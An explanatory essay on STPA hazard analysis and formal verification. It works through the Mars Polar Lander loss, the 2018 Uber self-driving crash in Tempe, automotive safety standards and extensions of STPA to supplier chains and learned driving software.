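# STPA hazard analysis of autonomous systems and the formal verification of safety constraints

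## How STPA treats safety as control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out, ideally before a system goes into service, how it could kill someone, damage something or fail at its job. It builds on an accident theory called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, published in 2004. In STAMP, an accident is a breakdown of control. A broken part can cause one, but so can a program that did exactly what its programmers intended, or a test result that never reached the people who needed it. An STPA study mainly produces a list of safety constraints, which are conditions the system must satisfy to avoid dangerous states. One example is "Aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart."

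Formal verification, which developed separately in computer science, means proving that every behaviour of a program, or of a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated condition. It complements hazard analysis, which produces conditions that verification can check. Leveson reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that STPA is now widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry.

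### Accidents as chains of failures

Most safety engineering tools are fifty to seventy years old, and they treat an accident as a chain of events that starts with a failure and ends with someone getting hurt. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a tank in their STPA handbook. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, which weakens until the operating pressure bursts the tank and fragments hit people nearby. An engineer who sees accidents this way tries to break the chain by using thicker metal, putting a barrier around the tank, or adding backups for parts that might fail.

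Analysts use two techniques to turn this picture into a calculation. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces what follows. A fault tree works backward from the loss to the failures of single parts, through "and" gates (all of these must happen) and "or" gates (any one is enough). The analyst then assigns a probability to each part's failure and combines the probabilities. For example, if a pump fails in one hour out of 10,000 and its backup does so equally often, multiplying the two probabilities gives one hour in 100 million in which both fail.

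That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Leveson and Thomas, who want to replace these methods, say the approach assumes that components operate independently, that each behaves the same in isolation as in the finished system, that there are no feedback loops, and that analysts can study interactions between two components at a time. They give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had valves to steer smoke away from the cabin, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered them, so a single fault caused both the hazard and the loss of protection against it.

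Fault-tree analysts try to allow for shared causes, but software is harder to account for because it does not wear out or break at random. A flawed program gives the same wrong answer every time the same situation comes up, and so does a second copy. Analysts therefore have no failure rate to put in the tree, and a spare copy adds little protection. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, complained of the many fault trees with boxes marked "Software Fails", which she called useless and misleading. Writing a second, different version of the program does not reliably solve the problem either. When NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra code that managed the redundancy.

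One of her cases is a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a gearbox ran low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just entered the reactor and the cooling water had not yet reached full flow, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Better parts would not have helped, since the computer had followed its instructions.

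### The Mars Polar Lander

The best-known example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth as planned to enter the atmosphere, and never made contact again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the findings of a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission. To save money, the project did not collect radio data during the descent, so the board could not rule out other explanations, but it had "little doubt" about the probable one. The report, also known as *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (Deep Space 2 was a pair of small probes that vanished with the lander), traces the fault through the software step by step.

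The lander used rocket engines for the last part of its descent. These had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the craft might tip over, so each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read every sensor a hundred times a second. If a sensor gave two "contact" readings in a row, the software counted this as a touchdown and set that sensor's variable to "true". At an altitude of 40 metres it would discard any sensor that was stuck on "contact", and from then on it would shut down the engines as soon as any healthy sensor's variable was "true".

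The legs unfolded much earlier, at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor give a false contact signal. In tests these pulses lasted on average between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read the sensor every 10 milliseconds, so any pulse of 20 milliseconds or more would produce two false readings in a row. The variable would then change to "true" while the craft was still more than a kilometre up, and no line of code reset it. At 40 metres the check for stuck sensors found nothing wrong, since the pulse had ended a minute before. The variable was still "true", so the software cut the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at 20 metres per second or slightly more. The team building the next lander fixed the fault by adding one line of code to reset the variable.

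In the slides *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) writes "No single component failed!", and Leveson likewise holds that every component met its specified requirements. JPL's findings qualify this claim. The system-level requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the craft had descended to 12 metres (later 40), but engineers left that rule out when they carried the requirements over into the software specification. The software therefore met its own specification but violated a system-level requirement. Even that requirement did not mention the false signals it was meant to guard against.

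A second complication counts somewhat in favour of the older methods. In the weeks before the landing, a team of more than fifty JPL specialists drew up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which had built the craft, described the software and how it had been tested, and the team was left with no concerns. Nobody had worked out the sequence by which components that were all working as intended would produce the premature signal.

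### One control loop

STAMP is an attempt to make such sequences visible. Leveson observes that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability in isolation, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it is connected to. Control, in the ordinary engineering sense of a feedback loop, keeps the whole system safe. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) develops the theory at book length.

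In a control loop, a controller issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it, usually through sensors. The controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the state of the process. A person's process model is a mental model. In software it is the values of some variables, and in a thermostat it may be a single number. The controller chooses each command based only on its process model.

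Thomas applies this loop to the lander. The controller was the touchdown software, and the process was the descent. The feedback was a contact signal that arrived while the craft was still in the air, so the process model showed it on the ground. The command was to shut down the engines, which would have been correct if the model had been accurate. This description applies whether or not a component failed, because a dead sensor and a healthy sensor jolted by an unfolding leg both put a false value into the process model.

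Treating safety as control works for people as well. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded during a restart. Both operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor, could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. When the pressure rose, a protection system closed an outlet as designed to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas. Leveson analysed the explosion with CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the STAMP method for analysing accidents. She found that operators had turned up the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and that they had no instrument showing how fast the temperature was rising.

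Control loops can also be arranged in levels. An operator supervises a computer, a company supervises the operator, and a regulator supervises the company, with commands going down and feedback coming up at each level. The lander's development had loops of this kind too. A test on 16 June 1997 had revealed the false signal from the legs, but when engineers went through the touchdown code together two weeks later, the one engineer who would probably have known about the signal was absent. This feedback had not reached the people who needed it to correct their understanding of the sensors.

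### Four steps, with a delivery robot

STPA applies this loop to a system before an accident happens. The analysis has four steps, which can be illustrated with an invented example of a robot that carries parcels along the pavement in a compartment with a door.

The first step is to name losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders refuse to accept, here an injury to anyone. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. "The robot moves while its door is open" is a hazard because a customer could have an arm in the compartment. "The robot stands still in a roadway" is another because a driver could be looking elsewhere. A broken door switch is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing down causes this early because analysts who do so easily overlook the less obvious ones.

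STPA inverts each hazard into a safety constraint. For example, "the robot moves while its door is open" becomes "the robot must not move while its door is open". A further constraint covers what must happen if the first is violated. If the robot does move with its door open, it must detect this and stop before anyone gets hurt. Neither constraint specifies a means, such as a lock or a sensor, which is chosen later.

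The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of all the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. A remote operator at the top sends the robot its destinations. Below the operator, an onboard program called the drive controller commands the wheels and gets feedback from a wheel-speed sensor and a switch on the door. The customer belongs in the diagram too, because a code typed on the lid releases the door. An arrow between two boxes means only that a command can travel that way, not that it will arrive or be obeyed. The diagram can already expose a flaw. Here the customer controls the door and the program controls the wheels, but they are connected only by the single switch on the door.

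In the third step, the analyst checks every command for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it, the controller gives it, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. For the command "drive", the result might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the drive controller |
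|---|---|---|
| Withheld | It does not give "drive" when the robot is standing in a roadway with its door closed | It must give "drive" when the robot is standing in a roadway with its door closed |
| Given | It gives "drive" while the door is open | It must not give "drive" while the door is open |
| Wrong time or order | It gives "drive" after the door has swung shut but before the latch has caught | It must not give "drive" until the latch has caught |
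| Wrong duration | It keeps "drive" on for more than half a second after the door comes open | It must end "drive" within half a second of the door coming open |

The most useful information in this table is the context that makes a command unsafe, since no engineer would build in a command that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the true state of the world. "Gives 'drive' when it wrongly takes the door to be closed" would be a mistake here, because a false belief explains an unsafe action, and explanations belong to the fourth step. A row stays in the table even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA analyzes the worst case, in which the safeguard doesn't work.

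The handbook calls the four categories "provably complete". Even if they are, the table may still be incomplete, because an analyst can fail to think of a context. For example, the rows above badly handle the case where the door comes open when the robot is halfway across a road. The last constraint requires the robot to stop, but stopping there puts it in the second hazard. No drive command is safe in that situation. STPA reveals the conflict, but the designers have to prevent it through ordinary design work, such as bolting the door before every crossing.

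The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which come in two kinds. One kind explains why a controller would issue an unsafe command. The controller may break down, its rules may be wrong, another controller may have passed it a bad instruction, or its process model may be false. For example, a parcel strap might press on the door switch, so that the program registers a closed door while the lid stands open. The switch works correctly, but it detects only pressure, which the designers had taken to mean a closed door. The handbook describes a similar case in aviation, in which an aircraft's automatic brakes fail to engage on landing because the wheels skim over a wet runway and turn too slowly to register as a touchdown.

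The other kind of scenario starts with a safe command that does not take effect. For example, the program ends the "drive" command while the robot is parked on a slope, but the brake slips and the robot rolls away from the customer with its door open. The hazard occurs even though the program has satisfied every row of the table. Each scenario gives the analyst a reason to change the design, here by fitting a sensor on the latch itself and a brake that grips when the power is off.

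None of the four steps uses probabilities. STAMP measures risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, and Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA also finds dangers that older methods miss. The four steps give the analyst a list of conditions, but they don't establish that the finished robot satisfies them.

### Testing, model checking and proof

The usual way to find out is to test. A test shows whether the real program or machine behaves correctly in a situation that somebody has chosen. The lander's three sensors were read a hundred times a second and could produce more than 10⁹⁰ sequences of readings in that time, so its engineers could try only a few, chosen according to what they thought might go wrong. They tested a sensor stuck permanently on "contact", which the software correctly ignored, but not one that signalled briefly and stopped. Their unit tests checked the software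 against its written requirements, and the relevant requirement had gone missing from those.

A test in June 1998 nearly exposed the fault. Technicians unfolded the legs of the actual spacecraft with the flight software running, but the sensors had been miswired because of an error in a drawing, so no signal got through. The technicians rewired them, pushed up on the footpads, and saw the touchdown register, but did not unfold the legs again. An engineer found the fault only after the loss, while testing the next lander. The engineer pressed a "touchdown" button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines cut out. Testing is also useful because it runs on the actual system, including any wiring errors, and can reveal faults that nobody was looking for.

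Model checking covers all situations instead of a chosen few, but it checks a model of the machine rather than the machine itself. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the steps between them, and writes the constraint as a specification, often in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always, eventually or next. A program then searches every state the model can reach. If it finds a violation of the specification, it returns a counterexample, the exact sequence of steps that led there.

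A first model of the robot can use three yes-or-no facts: whether the door is open, whether the wheels are turning, and whether the controller records the door as open. These give eight combinations. The search starts with the door closed and the wheels still. The controller issues "drive", the customer pulls the door open, and after two steps the robot is moving with its door open. The engineer adds a bolt that holds the door shut while the wheels turn, then runs the search again. It finds another violation, in which the customer opens the door while the robot is stationary and the controller, whose last reading of the door switch is a moment old, still records the door as closed and issues "drive". The engineer now requires the bolt to be fully engaged before the wheels start and to stay engaged until they stop. The search then checks every reachable state and finds no violation.

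This result is much stronger than a passed test because it shows that no sequence of events in the model, however long, leads to the hazard. But the model doesn't include slopes, so the robot whose brake slips on a slope can still roll away. The other limit is the model's size. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so thirty of them give more than a billion. Quantities such as speed and distance vary continuously, so they don't fit into a finite list unless the engineer simplifies them.

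Theorem proving avoids the counting by using a logical argument. For example, the statement "if the wheels are turning, the bolt is home" is true when the robot is switched on, because the wheels are still. The controller starts the wheels only when the bolt is home and withdraws the bolt only when the wheels have stopped, so no step can make the statement false. It therefore stays true at any speed and for as long as the robot runs. Proofs about real systems are far longer, and a computer checks each inference. A person or program must first find a statement that every step preserves, which is often the hard part. A failed proof attempt is less informative than a counterexample, because the constraint may be false or the prover may not have found the argument.

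A proof establishes that the specification follows from the assumptions about the program and its surroundings, but not that the specification is the right one. The lander's software specification called for a landing signal after two consecutive "contact" readings from a sensor that had passed its check, and did not restrict when those readings could occur. A proof that the code met this specification might well have succeeded.

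## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. As with the Mars lander, investigators found no broken part that explained the crash. The driving system reported no fault during the trip, and it handled the emergency as designed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

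### The last six seconds

To predict where an object would go, the software first classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and usually gave it a likely goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. The software then refined the prediction using the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier recorded positions.

However, whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and started again. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, which it treated as stationary, or to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could therefore predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her.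 Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplied the later classifications.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately moving along the next lane and standing still |
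| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

All this time Herzberg was walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her as if she would stay where she was. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far for that to work, and the software registered an emergency.

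The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the rules the software then followed. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, roughly three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second. This "action suppression" gave the software time to check that the danger was real and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added it because false alarms could otherwise make the car swerve or brake violently. But the software did not alert the operator when the second began. When the second ended, the software would brake up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

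The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reports a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to clear the car, which takes about half a second at a normal pace. Removing the one-second delay would probably not have gained her that half-second, because Uber also limited how quickly braking force could increase, so the brakes needed more than a second to reach the permitted maximum.

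The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again about six seconds before the crash. She looked up with one second left, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had come out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in clear view under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her.

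The NTSB therefore gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash, having led the company to assess risks inadequately, supervise its operators ineffectively, and do too little about automation complacency, which is people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. The other contributing causes were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

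### A CAST analysis

CAST, the method Leveson applied to the Moerdijk explosion, treats these causes as parts of one control structure. For each controller, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, and what information or beliefs explain its behavior. The hazard in Tempe was that the car approached a person with too little room to stop.

At the bottom of the control structure, the driving software commanded the brakes and steering and received feedback from the sensors. The operator could override it at any moment with the pedals, the wheel or a red knob. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, above the operator, wrote the software's rules and trained and disciplined the operators. Arizona, at the top, could set conditions for testing on its roads or stop it.

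**The driving software** was responsible for keeping the car clear of other road users. Its unsafe control action was to withhold braking while a person walked into the car's path. The sensors supplied the necessary feedback from 5.6 seconds before impact, but the process model was wrong because the software discarded the evidence that the object was crossing the road each time it relabeled the object. The emergency rule added a second omission, since it was meant to give the operator a chance to act but did not alert the operator.

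The operator was responsible for watching the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but she did not brake in time. Because she was looking at the phone, she missed the most important feedback, her view of the road, and the software's alarm came too late to replace it. Her beliefs about the car are harder to establish, but she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, so it is reasonable to infer that she had come to expect the car to cope. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable system can make its supervisor less likely to notice a failure. This doesn't fully explain her phone use, since Uber prohibited it while driving and covered the rule in training.

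Uber was responsible for making sure that the software and the operator together were safe enough for a public road, but several of its decisions removed protection. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber also cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. It reasoned that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and the change allowed it to run more cars.

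Uber knew little about what happened inside its test cars. Each had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash. Uber also had no dedicated safety manager. Macrae adds that staff who saw a danger could not halt testing, and that new software could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests.

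Uber's trainers taught operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. But the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block.

Arizona was responsible for overseeing tests on its roads, but it neither required an application nor reviewed Uber's plans. Under a rule from 1 March 2018, the state asked companies for a written statement about their cars' compliance with safety requirements, but only if they tested with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it filed nothing. The state seems to have assumed that a person in the driver's seat made a test car about as safe as any other, and it had no feedback that could have corrected this assumption. According to Macrae, Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked its licences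 for flouting the rules there. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invited developers to submit voluntary assessments of their own safety but did not evaluate them.

The software left the hardest emergencies to the operator, Uber's safety plan depended on the operator being attentive, and Arizona required little more than an operator. All three relied on the operator watching the road, but nobody checked during a drive whether the operator was doing so.

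### Eight methods applied to one crash

CAST is one of several ways to analyse an accident. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) applied eight of them to the Tempe crash. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, commissioned the study to choose a method for a national trial of road collision investigation. The eight included fault trees and AcciMap, a diagram that sorts the decisions and failures behind an accident into levels and connects them with arrows.

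Only CAST and AcciMap covered all six levels of the system, from equipment and surroundings up to government policy. The fault tree, for instance, included the phone, the disabled Volvo brakes and the eight-hour shifts, but not the regulators. In the study, CAST rated as complex, hard to use and slow, while AcciMap rated well on all three counts. AcciMap also satisfied six of seven principles of how accidents arise, more than any other method. Stanton acknowledges that AcciMap had an advantage here because both it and the principles come from Jens Rasmussen. Stanton recommended AcciMap for the trial.

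For police forces that need to train many investigators, this is sensible advice. The ratings are weaker evidence about which method explains accidents best, because they were the judgements of three human-factors experts, one of them Stanton, and the study did not test whether separate teams using the same method would reach the same conclusions. CAST also has a built-in classification of control flaws. AcciMap lacks one, and the study recommended developing it. The ratings also don't establish how well STPA finds hazards in a design, since the methods compared are for explaining accidents.

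The study also came out eight months before the NTSB's final report and relied on preliminary facts. It described the crossing as unlit and said Uber had disabled the Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride. The NTSB later found that the streetlights gave enough light to see Herzberg, and that Uber had disabled the braking because of technical conflicts. Stanton expected that new details would not change the comparison of methods, which is probably right for ratings such as ease of use. The CAST analysis's conclusion that the failures were "to do mainly with control rather than feedback" is harder to reconcile with the final report, which describes feedback problems at every level, including discarded positions, a silent one-second delay, unwatched recordings and a state that received no safety plan.

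### The dispute over the probable cause

Many people who use control analysis would object to the NTSB's choice of probable cause. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* describe "root cause seduction", in which investigators settle on an operator's error or a technical failure because a single cause gives them an illusion of control. They then fix the symptom but not the process that produced it, and the same accident happens again. Visual Expert, a human factors website, objects more narrowly that it is surprising for the NTSB to give first place to a person's failure to monitor automation when it accepted that people are very poor at this.

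The NTSB's wording is defensible. The operator was watching a show, which she knew was against the rules. That is worse than lether attention drift, and an attentive person would probably have prevented the death. The agency doesn't assign blame or legal liability, and its analysis went well beyond her. None of its six recommendations concerned the conduct of individual operators. Two went to the federal regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. Judging by METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019), the trade press didn't see the operator's conduct as the main message either.

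Changes to the car's systems might also have prevented the crash, so the evidence doesn't single out the operator. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, software from six months after the crash recognised her as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Both companies had an interest in their results, although independent track tests support Volvo's.

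The choice of cause matters mainly because it affects what an organisation does next. If the operator is the problem, the obvious remedy is to enforce the phone ban, which Uber had already tried. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the month before Herzberg died, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. A control analysis would have treated those 18 cases as feedback that the safety plan rested on a false assumption.

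Uber changed the control structure when it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block, and braked in an emergency without the one-second delay, even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Volvo's system stayed on. Each car carried two people again, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. Arizona had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the state had not changed its rules by the time of the NTSB's report in November 2019, so any other company could still test there as Uber had.

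## Hazard analysis of a fully automated car in design

Engineers apply STPA in the hope of fixing flaws in a car's control structure during design, rather than after a death, as Uber did. Continental, a German automotive supplier, tried this with the University of Stuttgart on a vehicle that was meant to drive with no input from anyone on board. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) reports that the analysis identified 24 accidents (the paper's term for losses), 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios.

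### One hazard from start to finish

The vehicle sensed its surroundings with cameras, radars and other sensors. Planning software chose a manoeuvre and calculated a trajectory, a timed list of points, each with a position, speed, acceleration and curvature. A motion controller turned the trajectory into requests to the engine, brakes and steering. In the control structure, the analysts drew the planning software as a controller called the "driving platform", with the trajectory as its command.

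The team alternated STPA with the car industry's usual procedure, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). In HARA, engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation to define a hazardous event. They rate the event by how severe the injuries would be, how often cars are in that situation, and how easily someone could still prevent the harm (controllability). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the most stringent measures. Nobody in this car was supposed to take over the driving, so the team gave every hazardous event the worst controllability rating.

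One chain from the paper runs like this:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Accident | The car hits an object moving ahead of it on a highway |
| Hazard | The car loses steering control because it received a wrong value for its own longitudinal torque (the turning force that speeds it up or slows it down) |
| HARA rating | Life-threatening or fatal, medium exposure, uncontrollable: level C |
| Safety goal | The car must not lose steering control while driving on a highway |
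| Unsafe control action | The driving platform does not provide a valid trajectory while the car is driving too fast on a highway |
| Constraint | The platform must always provide a valid trajectory while the car is driving on a highway |
| Scenario | The platform receives wrong signals from the backend (the remote servers that send it data) because communication is lacking |
| Constraint from the scenario | The platform must receive correct data from the backend without delay |

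In this scenario, a car on a highway could lose its trajectory because of a poor connection, even though every part of the car is working.

The constraint that follows from it is much less useful. Onboard software can't ensure that it receives correct data, because it doesn't control the network. The designers need a rule for when the data stop arriving or become outdated, such as slowing down and relying on the car's own sensors. STPA also requires such a constraint, but the published chain lacks one. Someone would also have to define a "valid" trajectory before anyone could test the earlier constraint, let alone prove it.

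The hazard names a wrong torque value, although Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep causes out of hazards. The unsafe control action also doesn't lead to that part of the hazard, because a missing trajectory would not make a torque reading wrong. The paper's other sample hazards include a failure to detect a moving obstacle and wrong data about the surroundings, which are also possible causes of a collision. The team probably reached 176 hazards by counting causes as hazards, so the number is a poor measure of how thorough they were.

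Abdulkhaleq and colleagues call STPA effective and efficient, but they report no working hours and did not compare their results with those of HARA alone on the same design. They make a better case that the two methods fit together. HARA supplies the risk ratings that STPA lacks, and its list of driving situations helps an analyst choose variables for the process model, such as the type of road. STPA's control structure helps engineers define the system they are rating. ISO 26262, the standard behind HARA, has no systematic procedure for doing this. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues warn that building a safety concept from the combined results takes a lot of expertise in both methods.

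### Two standards for one car

The industry splits this part of safety between two standards. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, addresses hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. It excludes their nominal performance, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong with them. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses "functional insufficiencies", in which the specification omits something or the equipment works as built but not well enough. Continental's lost connection would belong under the next edition of ISO 21448, because a gap in mobile coverage is not a malfunction of the car and the scope ISO gives for that edition includes communication with a back office that can affect a vehicle's decisions.

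Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues give the example of a kerb under snow in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (safety of the intended functionality). The designers have not provided for covered kerbs, so the car drives over it at a bus stop and injures someone waiting there. In ISO 21448, the snow is a "triggering condition", which activates the insufficiency in the design. An STPA analyst would include both the snow and the insufficiency in a loss scenario. Uber's rule of discarding an object's history was an insufficiency of the same kind.

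Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 requires STPA, though an appendix to ISO 21448 mentions it as one suitable method. Ahlbrecht and colleagues point out that STPA doesn't tell the analyst how to specify driving conditions systematically, which is a serious gap when looking for triggering conditions. ISO published the current edition of ISO 26262 in 2018 and that of ISO 21448 in 2022, and is revising both. A draft of ISO 26262's guideline volume went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, while the revision of ISO 21448 was still at the working-draft stage in July.

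The detailed instructions come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), or J3187, gives advice on applying STPA in any industry. SAE wrote the first edition, published a year earlier, for the car industry. In September 2023 it added an appendix on the safety of the intended functionality. A newer standard, J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), defines the terms, steps and deliverables that an STPA must have, so a customer who wants an STPA can write the standard into a contract.

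Carmakers are still working out how to combine these methods and standards. In *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (2026), Zhong, Fang and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker BYD describe the joint use of the two ISO standards as exploratory. They apply HARA's three ratings to unsafe control actions to narrow the search for causes. This saves work but brings likelihood back into STPA. Engineers can measure exposure, unlike a software failure rate, but a low exposure rating could lead an analyst to drop a rare situation that kills people.

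### What a supplier can see

A carmaker divides an automated driving system into levels, from the whole vehicle down to single sensors, and buys many of the parts from suppliers. STPA, however, assumes that one team can draw the entire control structure and add detail as the design progresses. For *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) interviewed 14 automotive safety experts about this mismatch. Twelve confirmed that carmakers and suppliers do not share all their technical information, and twelve said that the supplier of a subsystem does not receive a definition of the complete vehicle function. Eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios. A supplier without this information can't identify the hazards, as the first step of STPA requires.

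The analyses at different levels then become disconnected. The first edition of J3187 recommended fault trees or failure modes and effects analysis for subsystems. A supplier who follows that advice produces results with no systematic link to the carmaker's STPA, so when a component changes, nobody can easily tell which conclusions at the other levels need review. Guidance documents also differ on where the steps belong. J3187 and a US government guideline include the search for unsafe control actions in hazard identification. Nouri and colleagues object that hazards belong to the whole vehicle function, while both documents define unsafe control actions at the component or subsystem level.

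Their remedy, Sub-STPA, lets each company analyse only what it builds. The carmaker identifies losses and hazards for the whole vehicle and derives safety requirements for the parts. A supplier, such as one making a camera system, starts from those requirements instead of working out hazards. It draws a control structure of its own subsystem and treats everything outside as the process that supplies inputs and receives outputs. In the study's example, this cuts the diagram from eight elements to two. The supplier then looks for unsafe control actions and scenarios in the usual way and derives requirements for the next level down. Anyone can then trace a detailed requirement back to the injury it is meant to prevent.

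Such links might have exposed the rule missing from the Mars Polar Lander's software specification, because a check would have found a system-level requirement with no lower-level requirement linked to it. But requirements derived from higher levels can only reflect what someone at those levels already knows.

Nouri and colleagues showed the experts both methods without saying which was their own, and 11 of the 14 recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier. The vote is good evidence that Sub-STPA suits the way the industry is organised, but not that it finds hazards, because the example was hypothetical and nobody had tried the method on a real car. An obvious concern is that Sub-STPA leaves interactions between subsystems, which STPA is meant to catch, to the carmaker, who may not know the subsystems' internal design.

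### Software that learns from data

Developers of learned driving software choose the training data, the design of the neural network and the score that training should improve. Training then produces the rule that turns a camera image into a steering command. A wrong command may therefore result from a decision about data made months earlier, which a diagram of the finished car would not show.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All but two modelled only the system in operation and left out how developers had built it. None examined the inside of a learned component. The paper proposes an extension, DeepSTPA, that covers both, and applies it to automatic emergency braking software trained by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in simulation and adjusts itself to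 earn more reward.

An ordinary STPA of this software finds that the braking component may fail to give the correct signal. DeepSTPA also covers the developer who designs the reward. If the developer forgets a secondary goal, the software can train successfully on the incomplete reward and then brake wrongly on the road. DeepSTPA also covers faults inside the network. For example, a layer may scan its input too coarsely and lose information.

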